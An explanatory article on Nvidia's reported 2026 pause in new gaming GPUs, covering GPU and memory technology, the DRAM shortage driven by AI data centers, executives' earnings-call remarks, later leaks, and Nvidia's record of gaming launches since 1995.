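# Nvidia's 2026 pause in new gaming GPUs and its shift from gaming to AI data centers

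## Nvidia's two businesses and the memory chips they share

On 5 February 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Nvidia, the American chip designer, would not release a new graphics chip for gamers that year, because the AI boom had made memory chips scarce. It said this would be the first year in three decades without one. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly won't release new graphics cards this year* (2026), Nvidia put off an update to the RTX 50 series, its current line of gaming cards.

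Nvidia was founded in 1993 and started with graphics chips for personal computers. It sells its gaming chips under the GeForce brand. In the early 2010s it expanded into chips for artificial intelligence, and that business is now far larger than gaming. Data centers brought in about 93% of revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Both businesses sell variations of the same device and depend on memory from the same three manufacturers, so building AI data centers can affect which gaming products are available in shops.

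### What a GPU does

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Games need this because they have to calculate a color for every pixel in every frame. A 4K display has about 8.3 million pixels, so a game running at 60 frames a second has to produce roughly 500 million colors a second. The color of one pixel rarely depends on the color of the next, so a chip can work on thousands of them together. A PC's main processor has a handful of powerful cores for varied work, while the GPU in the RTX 5090, the top gaming card, has 21,760 much simpler ones, according to Nvidia's technical paper on the RTX 50 design.

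A game describes its world as a mesh of triangles. The GPU works out where each triangle falls on the screen and which pixels it covers, and then runs a short program, called a shader, for each pixel. Texture units fetch the colors and patterns that belong on the surface, and the cores calculate the light. One of the simplest lighting rules takes the direction in which the surface faces and the direction of the lamp, each written as three numbers, multiplies them in pairs and adds up the results:

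brightness = n₁l₁ + n₂l₂ + n₃l₃

Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, consist mostly of the same operation at greater length. Each unit in the network takes a list of input numbers, multiplies each by a weight that the network learned in training, and adds:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Both n and the number of units in a layer can run to many thousands. No unit needs the result of another unit in its own layer, so a GPU can calculate them in parallel, as it does with pixels. For a whole layer, this means multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). Nvidia builds special circuits for this, called tensor cores, into both its gaming and AI chips. The RTX 5090 has 680 of them. Games use them to run Nvidia's DLSS software, in which a neural network fills in pixels, and even whole frames, that the GPU would otherwise have to draw by the usual method.

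A gaming card is therefore also a small AI computer, and the size of its memory determines which AI models it can run. According to Nvidia, the image generator FLUX.dev takes up more than 23 gigabytes (GB) when its numbers are stored at the usual 16 bits each. Only the gaming cards with the most memory can hold it at that size. Storing the numbers at 4 bits each reduces the requirement to less than 10 GB.

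### A graphics card and an AI server

A graphics card is a circuit board that plugs into a PC and carries the GPU, separate memory chips around it, power circuits, a cooler and display sockets. Nvidia designs the GPU, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, and other companies supply the memory. The memory holds the textures, the triangles and the image being drawn. It has to supply data to thousands of cores at once, so its speed matters as much as its capacity.

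The RTX 5090's GPU has sixteen memory controllers, each connected to its own 2 GB memory chip by 32 data lines. Together, the chips provide 32 GB of memory over 512 lines. Each line carries 28 billion bits a second, so the total memory bandwidth is 512 × 28 ÷ 8, or 1,792 GB a second. The RTX 5080, the next card down, has half the data lines, half the memory (16 GB) and a little over half the bandwidth.

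The equivalent part in a data center is an AI accelerator, a GPU or similar chip built for AI work. Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, a set of online technical notes, describes the data-center version of Blackwell, the design Nvidia also uses in the RTX 50 cards. This version joins two very large pieces of silicon into one GPU with 192 GB of memory, which runs at 8,000 GB a second. That is six times as much memory as the RTX 5090 has, and it is about four and a half times as fast. Nvidia wires 72 of these GPUs into a rack so that they can work on a single AI model. Each rack holds more than 13,000 GB of memory, as much as over 400 RTX 5090s.

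Nvidia's professional cards fall between its gaming and data center products, and are used by engineers, film studios and companies that run AI models in the office. They have much more in common with gaming cards than the data center products do. Nvidia's paper on its professional line describes the same GB202 chip and type of memory used in the RTX 5090. At the launch of the RTX 50 series, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* noted that larger 3 GB memory chips, mounted on both sides of the board, would allow professional cards with up to 96 GB, as much as three RTX 5090s or six RTX 5080s.

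### Three kinds of memory from the same factories

All of this memory is DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. A DRAM chip stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second and loses everything when the power goes off. Three companies, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make most of the world's DRAM. Fortune (2026) puts their share of production at about 95%, and *DRAM Deficit*, a page from the University of Southern California, puts it at nearly 92%.

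DDR5 is the standard memory in current PCs and servers. Graphics cards use a faster type called GDDR, and the RTX 50 series has its newest version, GDDR7. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the GDDR7 specification in March 2024. It doubles the speed of the previous standard, to as much as 192 GB a second per chip, and JEDEC listed AI and networking among its uses alongside games. GDDR7 reaches this speed by sending data very fast over a modest number of lines. Each line uses three voltage levels. The memory on Nvidia's previous top card used four, which carried more data per cycle but made the levels harder to tell apart.

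High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, instead uses a very large number of lines. The manufacturer stacks several DRAM chips, and the stack sits right beside the processor, where thousands of short connections are practical. Naji, in *Total Recall*, a report for the investment bank William Blair, puts the connection at 16 times the width of an ordinary DDR channel. The latest version, HBM4, doubles that width to 2,048 bits. At 11 billion bits a second per line, a single stack can move about 2,800 GB a second, more than all sixteen memory chips on an RTX 5090 together. SK Hynix brought out HBM first, and Micron and Samsung followed.

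The finished products are not interchangeable. A gaming GPU has no circuits for connecting to an HBM stack, and an accelerator designed for HBM cannot use GDDR7. If Nvidia cancelled a gaming card, it could not put the leftover chips into its biggest AI racks. It could put them on professional cards, which therefore compete more directly with gaming cards for supply.

The rivalry starts earlier, in the factory, where every kind of DRAM is made from silicon wafers in a cleanroom and the manufacturer decides how much capacity each kind gets. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra gave the "trade ratio" between HBM and DDR5 as three to one, meaning that capacity that could have produced 300 GB of DDR5 yields about 100 GB of HBM. He said the ratio gets worse with each generation of HBM, and by June 2026 Micron was putting it at more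 than three to one, according to S&P Global (2026). Because the ratio refers to DDR5, it is only a rough guide to how much GDDR7 production HBM displaces. Manufacturers can't quickly escape the trade-off, since making more of every kind requires more cleanrooms. In December 2025 Micron expected the first wafers from its new factory in Idaho in mid-2027.

### Generations and refreshes

One way Nvidia renews its gaming cards is by releasing a new generation, a line of GPUs built on a new chip design. The three most recent are the RTX 30, 40 and 50 series. The last two digits of a card's name rank it within its line, so the RTX 4090 replaced the 3090, and the 5090 replaced the 4090. Over these generations, the number of cores on the top card rose from 10,496 to 16,384 and then to 21,760. Each generation contains several chips, and more than one card can use the same chip. For example, the RTX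 5080 and the cheaper RTX 5070 Ti both use the GB203 chip.

A refresh is an improved version of the current line, often with "Super" added to the name. Instead of designing a new chip, Nvidia can switch on parts that the original card left idle (the RTX 5090 uses 170 of the 192 processing blocks on a complete GB202), run the chip faster, or fit better memory. The RTX 40 series appeared in October 2022, its Super refresh in January 2024 and the RTX 50 series in January 2025. If Nvidia had kept the same 15-month interval between launch and refresh, the RTX 50 Super would have arrived around April 2026. According to The FPS Review's *No New RTX Gaming GPUs in 2026*, Nvidia had reportedly finished designing it before the memory shortage made it a lower priority.

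Memory is an obvious thing to improve in a refresh. Tom's Hardware noted that the 3 GB chips could take the RTX 5090 from 32 GB to 48 GB later in its life. The same swap would take a card with eight memory chips from 16 GB to 24 GB. This kind of update needs no new GPU from TSMC, but each card sold uses 50% more memory.

In the reported pause, "no new gaming GPU" means neither a new generation nor a refresh in 2026. The pause does not apply to production of the RTX 50 cards already on sale.

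### Nvidia's calendar

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 is roughly calendar 2026. The dates below are based on Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, and its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly equivalent.

| Nvidia's name for the period | Calendar dates |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026 |
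| First quarter of fiscal 2027 | 26 January to 26 April 2026 |
| Second quarter of fiscal 2027 | 27 April to 26 July 2026 |
| Third quarter of fiscal 2027 | 27 July to 25 October 2026 |
| Fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 | 26 October 2026 to 31 January 2027 |

Nvidia's fiscal years are easy to confuse with calendar years. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) uses the calendar year for what Nvidia calls the third quarter of fiscal 2027. For the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia reported $57.0 billion, about half as much. The last quarter of fiscal 2027 also has 14 weeks instead of 13, which will make growth in that quarter look somewhat faster than it was. Micron uses a different fiscal calendar and had already reported the first quarter of its fiscal 2026 by December 2025.

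Since the start of fiscal 2027, Nvidia has divided its revenue into two categories. Data Center is the AI business. Edge Computing covers PCs and game consoles, including GeForce, as well as workstations, robots, cars and equipment for mobile-phone networks.

### What could settle the question

Several things could explain a year without a new gaming GPU. Nvidia may have chosen to spend scarce memory on AI products because they earn more. Memory may have become so expensive that gamers would not have paid for an improved card, whatever Nvidia preferred. Nvidia may have had no competitor it needed to respond to. Or 2026 may have fallen in a gap between generations that would have existed anyway. These explanations can overlap, but only the first would mean that Nvidia had made gamers a lower priority.

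People who know about the decision can speak most directly to the motive, but anonymous sources may know only part of it, and executives have customers and shareholders to please. Founder Jensen Huang, who was chief executive when Nvidia reportedly made the decision, stepped down before the November 2026 results, and finance chief Colette Kress is now interim chief executive. Past launch dates can show whether a year without a new gaming GPU is as unusual as The Information reported, but not why it happened. Nvidia's accounts can show how much the company has come to depend on data centers, but they are less precise about gaming because they now group GeForce with robots and cars.

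The case that Nvidia deliberately diverted memory from gaming is weaker if a gigabyte earns only slightly more in an AI product than in a gaming card. Prices and shipments can show how gamers were affected, since a delayed refresh matters much less if existing cards stay plentiful and affordable. The pause can also be compared with earlier shortages, when the rival buyers were cryptocurrency miners rather than AI companies. If other chipmakers with different products and customers also cut back on consumers in 2026, the cause is more likely to lie in the memory market than in anything specific to Nvidia.

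## What reporters and Nvidia have said about the decision

Most of what the public knows about Nvidia's motive comes from two unnamed sources in a February story in The Information. Wayne Ma and Qianer Liu, who wrote the story, described them as having direct knowledge of the matter. Nvidia's executives have since spoken on the record about memory, prices and the supply of gaming cards, and PC hardware websites have published several more leaks.

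### The report of 5 February 2026

According to the two people, Nvidia typically launches a new generation of gaming GPUs every other year and a refresh in the years between. Nvidia had already finished designing the refresh scheduled for 2026, code-named Kicker. The story is behind a paywall, but Overclock3D's *Nvidia delays next-gen RTX 60 series GPUs to 2028, report claims* and Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60 reportedly delayed until 2028* quote passages from it that had appeared on Reddit.

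The name Kicker was new to the writer of HotHardware's *NVIDIA May Push Back Launch Of RTX 50 Super* (2026), who took it to mean the RTX 50 Super cards that people had been predicting for months. Club386 listed their rumored specifications:

| Rumored card | Memory | Gain in memory | Gain in cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 Super | 18 GB | 6 GB | 256 |
| RTX 5070 Ti Super | 24 GB | 8 GB | none |
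| RTX 5080 Super | 24 GB | 8 GB | none |

If the rumors were right, each card would have had 50% more memory, from 3 GB chips, and only the RTX 5070 Super would have gained cores, about 4% more. That would have made Kicker mostly a memory upgrade, so Nvidia couldn't have saved it by leaving out the extra memory. PC Gamer's *Nvidia reportedly won't release any new RTX graphics cards this year* (2026) similarly argued that a refresh offering only more speed would probably have attracted few buyers, because owners can already run the current cards faster than their rated speed.

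In December 2025, Nvidia's managers told employees and suppliers that they were delaying Kicker and gave no new date, according to The Information's sources. The managers said "one reason" was the global memory shortage, which had raised prices, and the need to prioritize memory production for the AI chip business.

That explanation combines two motives, the price of memory and a choice to favor AI customers, and the words "one reason" allow for others. Writers at two outlets offered their own suggestions. HotHardware suggested that Nvidia may have felt little pressure to release faster cards because its rival AMD had not really challenged its top models. PC Gamer pointed to the limited capacity at TSMC, which Nvidia could use more profitably for AI GPUs.

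The managers' reported statement that AI needed the memory more is the most direct evidence that Nvidia knowingly put gaming second. The account is second-hand, and managers do not always give suppliers their full reasons. A shortage is also a convenient excuse because it is nobody's fault, but the managers did not have to mention AI if they only wanted an excuse.

The Information published its story in February 2026, about two months after the managers changed the plan. They were reacting to the memory market of late 2025, so the price increases of spring and summer 2026 may explain why the delay lasted but not why it began. A December decision also fits with Nvidia not showing the Super cards at CES, the big technology trade show held each January. According to Club386, people had expected Nvidia to show the cards there and start selling them in the second quarter of 2026.

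In this account, the managers postponed one product indefinitely but did not announce a year without new gaming GPUs. The two sources predicted that Nvidia would release none in 2026, and a single new card would have proved them wrong. No RTX 50 Super card had appeared by 11 November, according to *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080?* (Lilly, 2026), which gives their prediction some support.

The Information also reported that Nvidia was cutting production of the RTX 50 cards already on sale. According to PC Gamer, only one of the two people said this. It was consistent with reports from late 2025 that Nvidia was considering production cuts of up to 40% for 2026. Those reports also described a plan to supply GPUs without memory to the companies that build graphics cards, which would have had to find their own. The 40% figure described a possible plan, so it doesn't measure how many cards Nvidia actually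 withheld.

TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans No New Gaming GPU in 2026 Amid Memory Tightness* (2026) summarized the figures on Nvidia's business that Ma and Liu used to support their sources' account. Gaming GPUs brought in about 8% of revenue in the nine months to October 2025, compared with about 35% in the same period of 2022. The division that includes AI chips had an operating margin of about 65%, against roughly 40% for the division that includes gaming. These figures suggest a plausible motive, but they don't show that Nvidia acted on it.

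The Information also noted that people other than gamers were waiting for new cards. US export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China, so universities, startups and the technology units of state-owned companies there have increasingly used Nvidia's latest gaming GPUs to train and run AI models.

### When the RTX 60 series was due

The many articles published in the days after 5 February summarized one story, so they do not confirm it independently. They also differ on one of its dates.

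Tom's Guide's *Nvidia won't release new gaming GPU for 'first year in three decades'* (2026) mistakenly gave the end of 2027 as the new date for mass production of the RTX 60 series, the next generation. That was the original date, according to TrendForce, PC Gamer and HotHardware, which reported that production is now due to start later. The passage quoted by Overclock3D confirms that the series "was originally scheduled to begin mass production at the end of 2027".

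Only one of the two people gave information about the original schedule. HotHardware noted that nothing indicated how long the new delay would be. Several writers put 2028 in their headlines, a year they had deduced themselves, since the cards can't go on sale before then if production no longer starts at the end of 2027.

The successors to the RTX 50 series might not have gone on sale before 2028 even under the old plan. Factories start mass production some time before a launch, and Club386 thought the original schedule pointed to an announcement at CES in January 2028. That would have been three years after the RTX 50 series, which came 27 months after the RTX 40 series.

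If the source was right, Nvidia was already planning an unusually long wait between generations before the managers' decision in December, so 2026 would have had no new generation even without a memory shortage. The delay to Kicker then left the year with no new gaming GPUs. A natural gap between generations would therefore explain the missing generation but not the missing refresh.

### Nvidia's response and the February earnings call

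An Nvidia spokesperson told The Information that the company was still shipping all its GeForce products and was working closely with suppliers to get as much memory as possible, according to TrendForce. The statement was about existing cards, and Nvidia could ship every model while making fewer of each, whether or not it had delayed the refresh.

On Nvidia's 25 February call with investment analysts, finance chief Colette Kress said quarterly gaming revenue had risen 47% in a year to $3.7 billion, thanks to strong demand and improved supply, according to the official transcript, NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The quarter ran from late October to 25 January, so it included the December decision. Nvidia apparently delayed the refresh while its existing cards were selling well, so a lack of interest from gamers is unlikely to explain the delay. The sales figures don't show how many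 gamers would have bought a more expensive card with more memory.

Kress then warned that supply constraints would hold gaming back in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 "and beyond". She said demand was still strong and shops and distributors had healthy stocks. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, asked whether gaming could still grow over the full year given the memory problems. Kress replied that Nvidia would love more supply, but "for a couple quarters, it is going to be very tight". She added that growth might be possible if things improved by the end of the year, but it was too early to know.

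News outlets repeated the remark widely and sometimes named the wrong speaker. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns of constrained supply of gaming GPUs* attributed it to Jensen Huang, then chief executive, but the transcript lists Kress as the speaker. Huang's prepared remarks that day were about AI customers and partners, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

Tom's Hardware also noted that Kress did not say what was in short supply. Nvidia might have been short of GDDR7, or it might have been making fewer gaming GPUs because it was using its reserved capacity at TSMC for AI GPUs. Memory is the more natural reading, since Rasgon had asked specifically about it and Kress did not correct him.

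TechSpot, which correctly credited Kress, went further and wrote that her warning about supply was "essentially confirming" that no RTX 50 Super cards would appear soon, and perhaps never. That was a reasonable guess, because a company that can't get enough parts for its current cards is unlikely to launch versions that need 50% more memory. But Kress was talking about supply and revenue, and she could have given the same warning if Nvidia still planned to launch the refresh in the autumn.

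### Gaming's place in the company

By the next call, on 20 May, gaming no longer had its own line in the results. In NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress introduced the two new revenue categories and described Edge Computing as covering "devices for agentic and physical AI", including PCs and game consoles. Agentic AI means programs that carry out tasks on their own, and physical AI means robots and self-driving machines.

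Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked why Nvidia had changed the categories. Huang said the company wanted investors to understand its business better, and described the variety of places where AI now runs. His examples for the edge included self-driving cars, robots, factory computers and radio base stations.

The change in Nvidia's accounts shows how it wanted investors to see the company. Three months earlier, Kress had reported on gaming as a separate business, but now Nvidia counted gaming PCs among several devices for running AI. This doesn't prove that Nvidia cares less about GeForce. Companies often rearrange their accounts as they grow, and Huang's explanation is believable for a business that now sells AI equipment to many kinds of customer.

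Her explanation for the weakness in gaming also changed. In February she attributed it to a lack of supply rather than a lack of demand. In May she said that consumer demand had fallen modestly because memory and complete systems cost more, while professional workstations had helped push Edge Computing revenue up 29% in a year to $6.4 billion. Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics market, reported that Edge Computing revenue grew to $7.2 billion the following quarter on strong workstation sales, while high prices again held back demand for consumer PCs.

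The two explanations can both be true, because scarcity raises prices and higher prices drive away some buyers. But Nvidia looks more responsible if the problem is supply, since gamers can ask why it didn't set aside more memory for them. If demand has fallen, the company can say it is selling what people are willing to buy. Kress's May comments fit the view that expensive memory would have made Kicker hard to sell, but they came five months after the managers' decision and described a market in which memory prices had already discouraged some buyers.

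On 26 August, Kress told investors that Nvidia's gross margin would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the end of the fiscal year because memory prices had risen more than Nvidia had expected and were still rising. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), she said the shortage was "driven in large part by the AI buildout itself" and described it as a symptom of the same surge in demand that was driving Nvidia's own growth.

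The Information's account depends on the claims that the AI boom made memory scarce and that Nvidia responded by putting AI products ahead of gaming cards. Kress confirmed to investors, on the record, that the shortage was connected to AI, and she had little reason to worry them with an invented problem. But she was not talking about gaming cards and did not say how Nvidia divided the memory it could get.

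Her outlook had also worsened since February, when she allowed for some improvement in gaming supply by the end of the year. In August she expected supply to remain a bottleneck for the whole company until at least the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. She said customers' forecasts implied that revenue could double that fiscal year, but Nvidia expected growth of only about 70% because it could not get enough supply. While AI customers are waiting for products, any part that both businesses can use could go to them instead of to gaming.

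According to Nvidia, Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, and Kress became interim chief executive while remaining finance chief. Blackwood (2026) reported in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that when Nvidia published its results five days later, Kress focused on Vera Rubin, its new AI system for data centers. She said Nvidia's roadmap was "on track". All business outside data centers, including gaming, brought in about $8.2 billion.

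Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied in these statements that 2026 would be a year without a new gaming GPU. It had never announced Kicker, so it didn't have to cancel it publicly. As late as November, Lilly was treating the existence of an RTX 50 Super series as a rumor.

### Later leaks about the missing cards

On 18 July, *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* (Morales, 2026) relayed an unofficial report that the refreshed cards were ready but memory prices were holding them back. The cards needed 3 GB GDDR7 chips, which reportedly cost two to three times as much as the 2 GB chips on the current cards but provide 50% more memory. Using them would probably have made the cards far more expensive than Nvidia intended.

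This matches The Information's claim that the design was finished, but that detail could have been repeated from the February story. The reported reasons differ slightly. In December the managers had reportedly mentioned both high prices and the needs of the AI business, while the July report blamed only cost. Nvidia might release the cards once memory becomes cheaper if cost was the only problem, but cheaper memory may not be enough if AI customers come first.

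On 21 September, *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a prediction from a "prominent leaker", someone who publishes supposed inside information about unreleased products. The leaker predicted that the next generation might not arrive before 2028, with gaming a lower priority than data centers. A 2028 release would not necessarily mean a delay, because Nvidia had reportedly planned before the shortage to start mass production at the end of 2027, and those cards would probably have gone on sale in 2028 too.

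In the autumn, Nvidia was rumoured to be about to replace the 16 GB RTX 5080 with a 24 GB version, possibly in January 2027. Lilly traced the rumour to a post on an affiliate of Board Channels, an insider forum for the PC hardware supply chain in China. A few days after the post, another report claimed that Nvidia had not yet sent card makers the design kits they needed, which suggested that the launch would slip. By 11 November, according to what Lilly called "unofficial chatter", Nvidia had scrapped the 24 GB card because GDDR7 had become too expensive, and was reactivating the 16 GB model.

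Within a few weeks, the card had gone from nearly ready to late to canceled. Nvidia may have changed its mind that quickly, since memory prices were moving fast, or some of the leaks may have been wrong. Outsiders have no good way to tell, because neither a canceled product nor an invented one reaches shops. The forum post also put the launch in 2027, so a launch on that schedule would not have contradicted the February report. The cancellation concerned only the RTX 5080, so the fate of the other two rumored cards remains unclear.

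The leaks are weaker evidence than the February report. The Information said its two sources had direct knowledge, and their main prediction could have been proved wrong at any time during the year. The September prediction fits both Nvidia's old schedule and a new one, and the autumn rumors contradicted each other. The July and November reports both give the explanation that GDDR7 was too expensive. This agrees with Kress's public remarks about memory prices, so it is more believable than the details about particular cards.

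### How much memory, and where it went

People who heard managers explain why and when they delayed a product can repeat the explanation, but neither The Information's sources nor Kress gave a figure for the amount of memory involved.

According to the rumored specifications, Nvidia saves 8 GB of memory each time it sells a customer an ordinary RTX 5080 instead of a 24 GB version. If it cuts production and doesn't build an ordinary RTX 5080, it saves 16 GB. The total saving depends on how many Super cards Nvidia had planned to sell and how many RTX 50 cards it decided not to make. If both numbers were small, the pause would have freed very little memory for AI.

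It is also unclear where any freed memory went. The managers reportedly spoke of prioritizing "memory production", but Nvidia doesn't make memory. It can ask its suppliers to make more HBM for its largest AI systems, or keep buying GDDR7 and put it on professional cards. According to Club386, the 3 GB chips intended for the Super cards are the same kind that Nvidia uses on professional cards such as the RTX Pro 6000.

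Some circumstantial evidence suggests that professional cards contributed to the shortage of gaming cards. In the same quarter as the December decision, Nvidia launched the RTX PRO 5000, a workstation card with 72 GB of memory, which Kress described on the February call as a product for AI developers. It has as much memory as three of the rumored 24 GB gaming cards. Nvidia reported that revenue from professional graphics rose 159% in a year to $1.3 billion. But higher prices or a better product range could also have raised that revenue, and Kress did not connect the professional cards to the shortage.

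## The record of gaming GPU releases since 1995

The Information reported that 2026 would be Nvidia's first year in three decades without a new gaming GPU, which TrendForce relayed more exactly as "nearly three decades". Public launch dates confirm the claim for desktop graphics cards. Nvidia released at least one new gaming GPU every year from 1997 to 2025, a run of 29 years, and the last year without one was 1996.

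The table lists the main launches by the year the products went on sale. "More models" means additional cards in a line Nvidia had already started.

| Year | Main gaming launches | Type of launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | NV1 | First product |
| 1996 | None | |
| 1997 | RIVA 128 | New generation |
| 1998 | RIVA TNT | New generation |
| 1999 | RIVA TNT2, GeForce 256 | Refresh, new generation |
| 2000 | GeForce 2 | New generation |
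| 2001 | GeForce 3 | New generation |
| 2002 | GeForce 4 | New generation |
| 2003 | GeForce FX | New generation |
| 2004 | GeForce 6 | New generation |
| 2005 | GeForce 7 | New generation |
| 2006 | GeForce 8 | New generation |
| 2007 | GeForce 8600 GT, 8800 GT | More models |
| 2008 | GeForce 9, GTX 280 | Refresh, new generation |
| 2009 | GTX 285, GT 220, GT 240 | Refresh, more models |
| 2010 | GTX 480, GTX 580 | New generation, refresh |
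| 2011 | GTX 560 Ti | More models |
| 2012 | GTX 680 | New generation |
| 2013 | GTX 780 | Refresh |
| 2014 | GTX 750 Ti, GTX 980 | New generation |
| 2015 | GTX 960, GTX 980 Ti | More models |
| 2016 | GTX 1080 | New generation |
| 2017 | GTX 1080 Ti, GT 1030 | More models |
| 2018 | RTX 2080 | New generation |
| 2019 | GTX 1660 Ti, RTX 20 Super | More models, refresh |
| 2020 | RTX 3080 | New generation |
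| 2021 | RTX 3060, RTX 3080 Ti | More models |
| 2022 | RTX 3090 Ti, RTX 4090 | More models, new generation |
| 2023 | RTX 4070, RTX 4060 | More models |
| 2024 | RTX 40 Super | Refresh |
| 2025 | RTX 50 series | New generation |
| 2026 | RTX 5070 laptop GPU with 12 GB | Memory variant |

### The empty year of 1996

Nvidia's first chip, the NV1, sold badly. It built objects out of curved four-sided patches, while most of the industry was settling on triangles. Microsoft's Direct3D, the software many Windows games use to control the graphics chip, came out in 1996 and also used triangles. Nvidia was also working on a chip for a Sega console, but Sega chose another supplier. Nvidia then put its remaining money into the RIVA 128, which drew triangles and came out in August 1997.

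Nvidia released nothing in 1996 because it had nothing ready to sell. In 2026 it reportedly had a finished design, and NVIDIA (2026) reported a net profit of $59.7 billion for the quarter that ended in July. A list of launches shows the same gap in both years, which is one reason readers can't infer a company's motive from such a list.

Nvidia was founded in 1993, put its first chip on sale in 1995, and introduced the GeForce name in 1999. The run of yearly releases under that brand is therefore 27 years, although some retellings say Nvidia has released a new GeForce card every year for three decades. Others start the run in the early 1990s, before Nvidia had a chip on sale.

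### New chips, new cards and new versions

The Information's claim about a new graphics chip is wrong if "new chip" means a new piece of silicon. Nvidia's main gaming launches in 2024 were three RTX 40 Super cards in January, all using chips from earlier RTX 40 products. By that definition, 2024 was the first year since 1996 without a new gaming chip, and 2026 is the second.

Few people exclude refreshes from the count. Shops and reviewers treat a Super card as a new product. The Information's sources did too, since the 2026 launch they described as delayed was a refresh. If refreshes count, Nvidia had a launch in 2024 but not in 2026.

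Nvidia released little new gaming hardware in a few other years. In 1997 it released only the RIVA 128. In 2009 its expensive new cards used a revised version of its 2008 chip, and its new chips went into cheap cards such as the GT 220. It also launched the GeForce 100 and 300 series that year, which were older cards under new names, mostly for PC manufacturers. In 2017 its only entirely new gaming chip went into the GT 1030, one of its slowest cards, although the much faster GTX 1080 Ti also came out that year. Nvidia also kept launching cards during the cryptocurrency and pandemic shortages.

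The 2026 gap is partly due to launch timing. Nvidia started the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series in September or October, so many of the cheaper cards in each line arrived the following year. The RTX 50 series started in January 2025, and its cheapest desktop card, the RTX 5050, came out that July, according to Jin (2026) in *GeForce RTX 5050 с 9 ГБ GDDR7 появится*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Nvidia had therefore launched the full desktop range within about six months, which left the refresh as the obvious product for 2026. Delaying the RTX 5050 until January 2026 would have given that year a release without benefiting gamers.

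Counting months avoids this problem. By December 2026, 17 months had passed since the RTX 5050 went on sale, and Nvidia had released no new desktop card apart from memory variants. The longest comparable gap since 1997 was about 12 months, between the last RTX 40 Super card and the RTX 5090. So the pause is unusual even without the calendar effect, but a 17-month gap after 29 years of regular launches is less dramatic than "first in three decades" might suggest.

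### GeForce products in 2026

Nvidia added at least one GPU to the GeForce range in 2026, a version of the RTX 5070 laptop GPU with 12 GB of memory instead of 8 GB. It announced the chip, due in laptops around June, in a late April post about a driver update. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Officially Launches RTX 5070 Laptop GPU 12GB Configuration, Ships June-ish* (2026) called this "a strange way to announce a new GPU". The German laptop brand XMG began selling its first laptop with the chip on 9 July, according to a press release that Hartware published as *XMG APEX 17 erhält RTX 5070 mit 12 GB* (2026). The laptop cost €285 more than the same model with an RTX 5060.

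Nvidia confirmed to Club386 that memory was the only difference between the two versions (*It's official*). Both have the GB206 chip and 4,608 cores. The new version has four 3 GB memory chips instead of four 2 GB chips, on the same 128 data lines, so its memory is larger but no faster. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX* page lists a memory bandwidth of 384 GB a second for both.

Windows Report's *NVIDIA launches GeForce RTX 5070 Laptop GPU with 12GB GDDR7 model* quotes a statement in which Nvidia said that memory supply was constrained and that the new version gave its partners "access to an additional pool of memory". In April, Nvidia was using 3 GB chips to get around the shortage, while the desktop refresh that reportedly needed the same chips was still on hold.

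This makes it harder to argue that Nvidia couldn't get 3 GB chips at all, but they may still have been too expensive or too scarce for a full desktop launch. A 24 GB graphics card needs eight of the chips, as many as two of these laptops use. XMG warned in PC Gamer's *Nvidia has quietly announced the 12 GB RTX 5070 mobile* that memory prices would push the 12 GB version close to the price of the faster RTX 5070 Ti.

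This GPU is a new gaming release for 2026 if every new GeForce model counts, including laptop parts and memory variants. That definition is generous, because Nvidia did not change the chip, the number of cores or the memory speed, and people with desktop PCs could not buy the GPU.

Several other GeForce products that reached shops in 2026 were older models. Liu (2026) reports in *Memory famine compels GPU vendors to re-release 2020 graphics cards* that graphics card companies brought the RTX 3060 and RTX 3050 back to the Asian market in June. The 12 GB RTX 3060 returned to US shops later that month, more than five years after its launch. Kampman (2026) notes in *Legacy Nvidia RTX 3060 12GB returns to retail* that Jensen Huang had earlier called reviving older GPUs a "good idea". In July, Lilly (2026) found an MSI version of the card for $329.99, about its launch price, as described in *GPUs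 Too Expensive?*.

The card maker Palit announced a new version of the RTX 3060, the Infinity 2 OC, which Nasir (2026) described as a stopgap in *Palit officially announces RTX 3060 return with 'new' Infinity 2 OC launch*. The card has a new cooler and circuit board, but its GPU dates from 2021. It had a practical advantage in 2026 because it uses GDDR6 memory rather than the GDDR7 that Nvidia was struggling to get.

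Rumors also described a version of the RTX 5050 with 9 GB of GDDR7, presumably from three 3 GB chips. Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5050 9GB May Be Dead* that the companies that would build it had heard nothing from Nvidia by 1 July. Two days later, Jin reported that Nvidia wanted to sell its stock of RTX 3060s before releasing the new card.

In June, *Nvidia's RTX 50 Super GPUs will allegedly show up in early 2027* (Hayton, 2026) relayed a rumor that the whole Super series would launch in early 2027, but the reported cancellation of the 24 GB RTX 5080 in November has made that less likely. A January launch would shorten the pause but still leave 2026 without a new gaming GPU.

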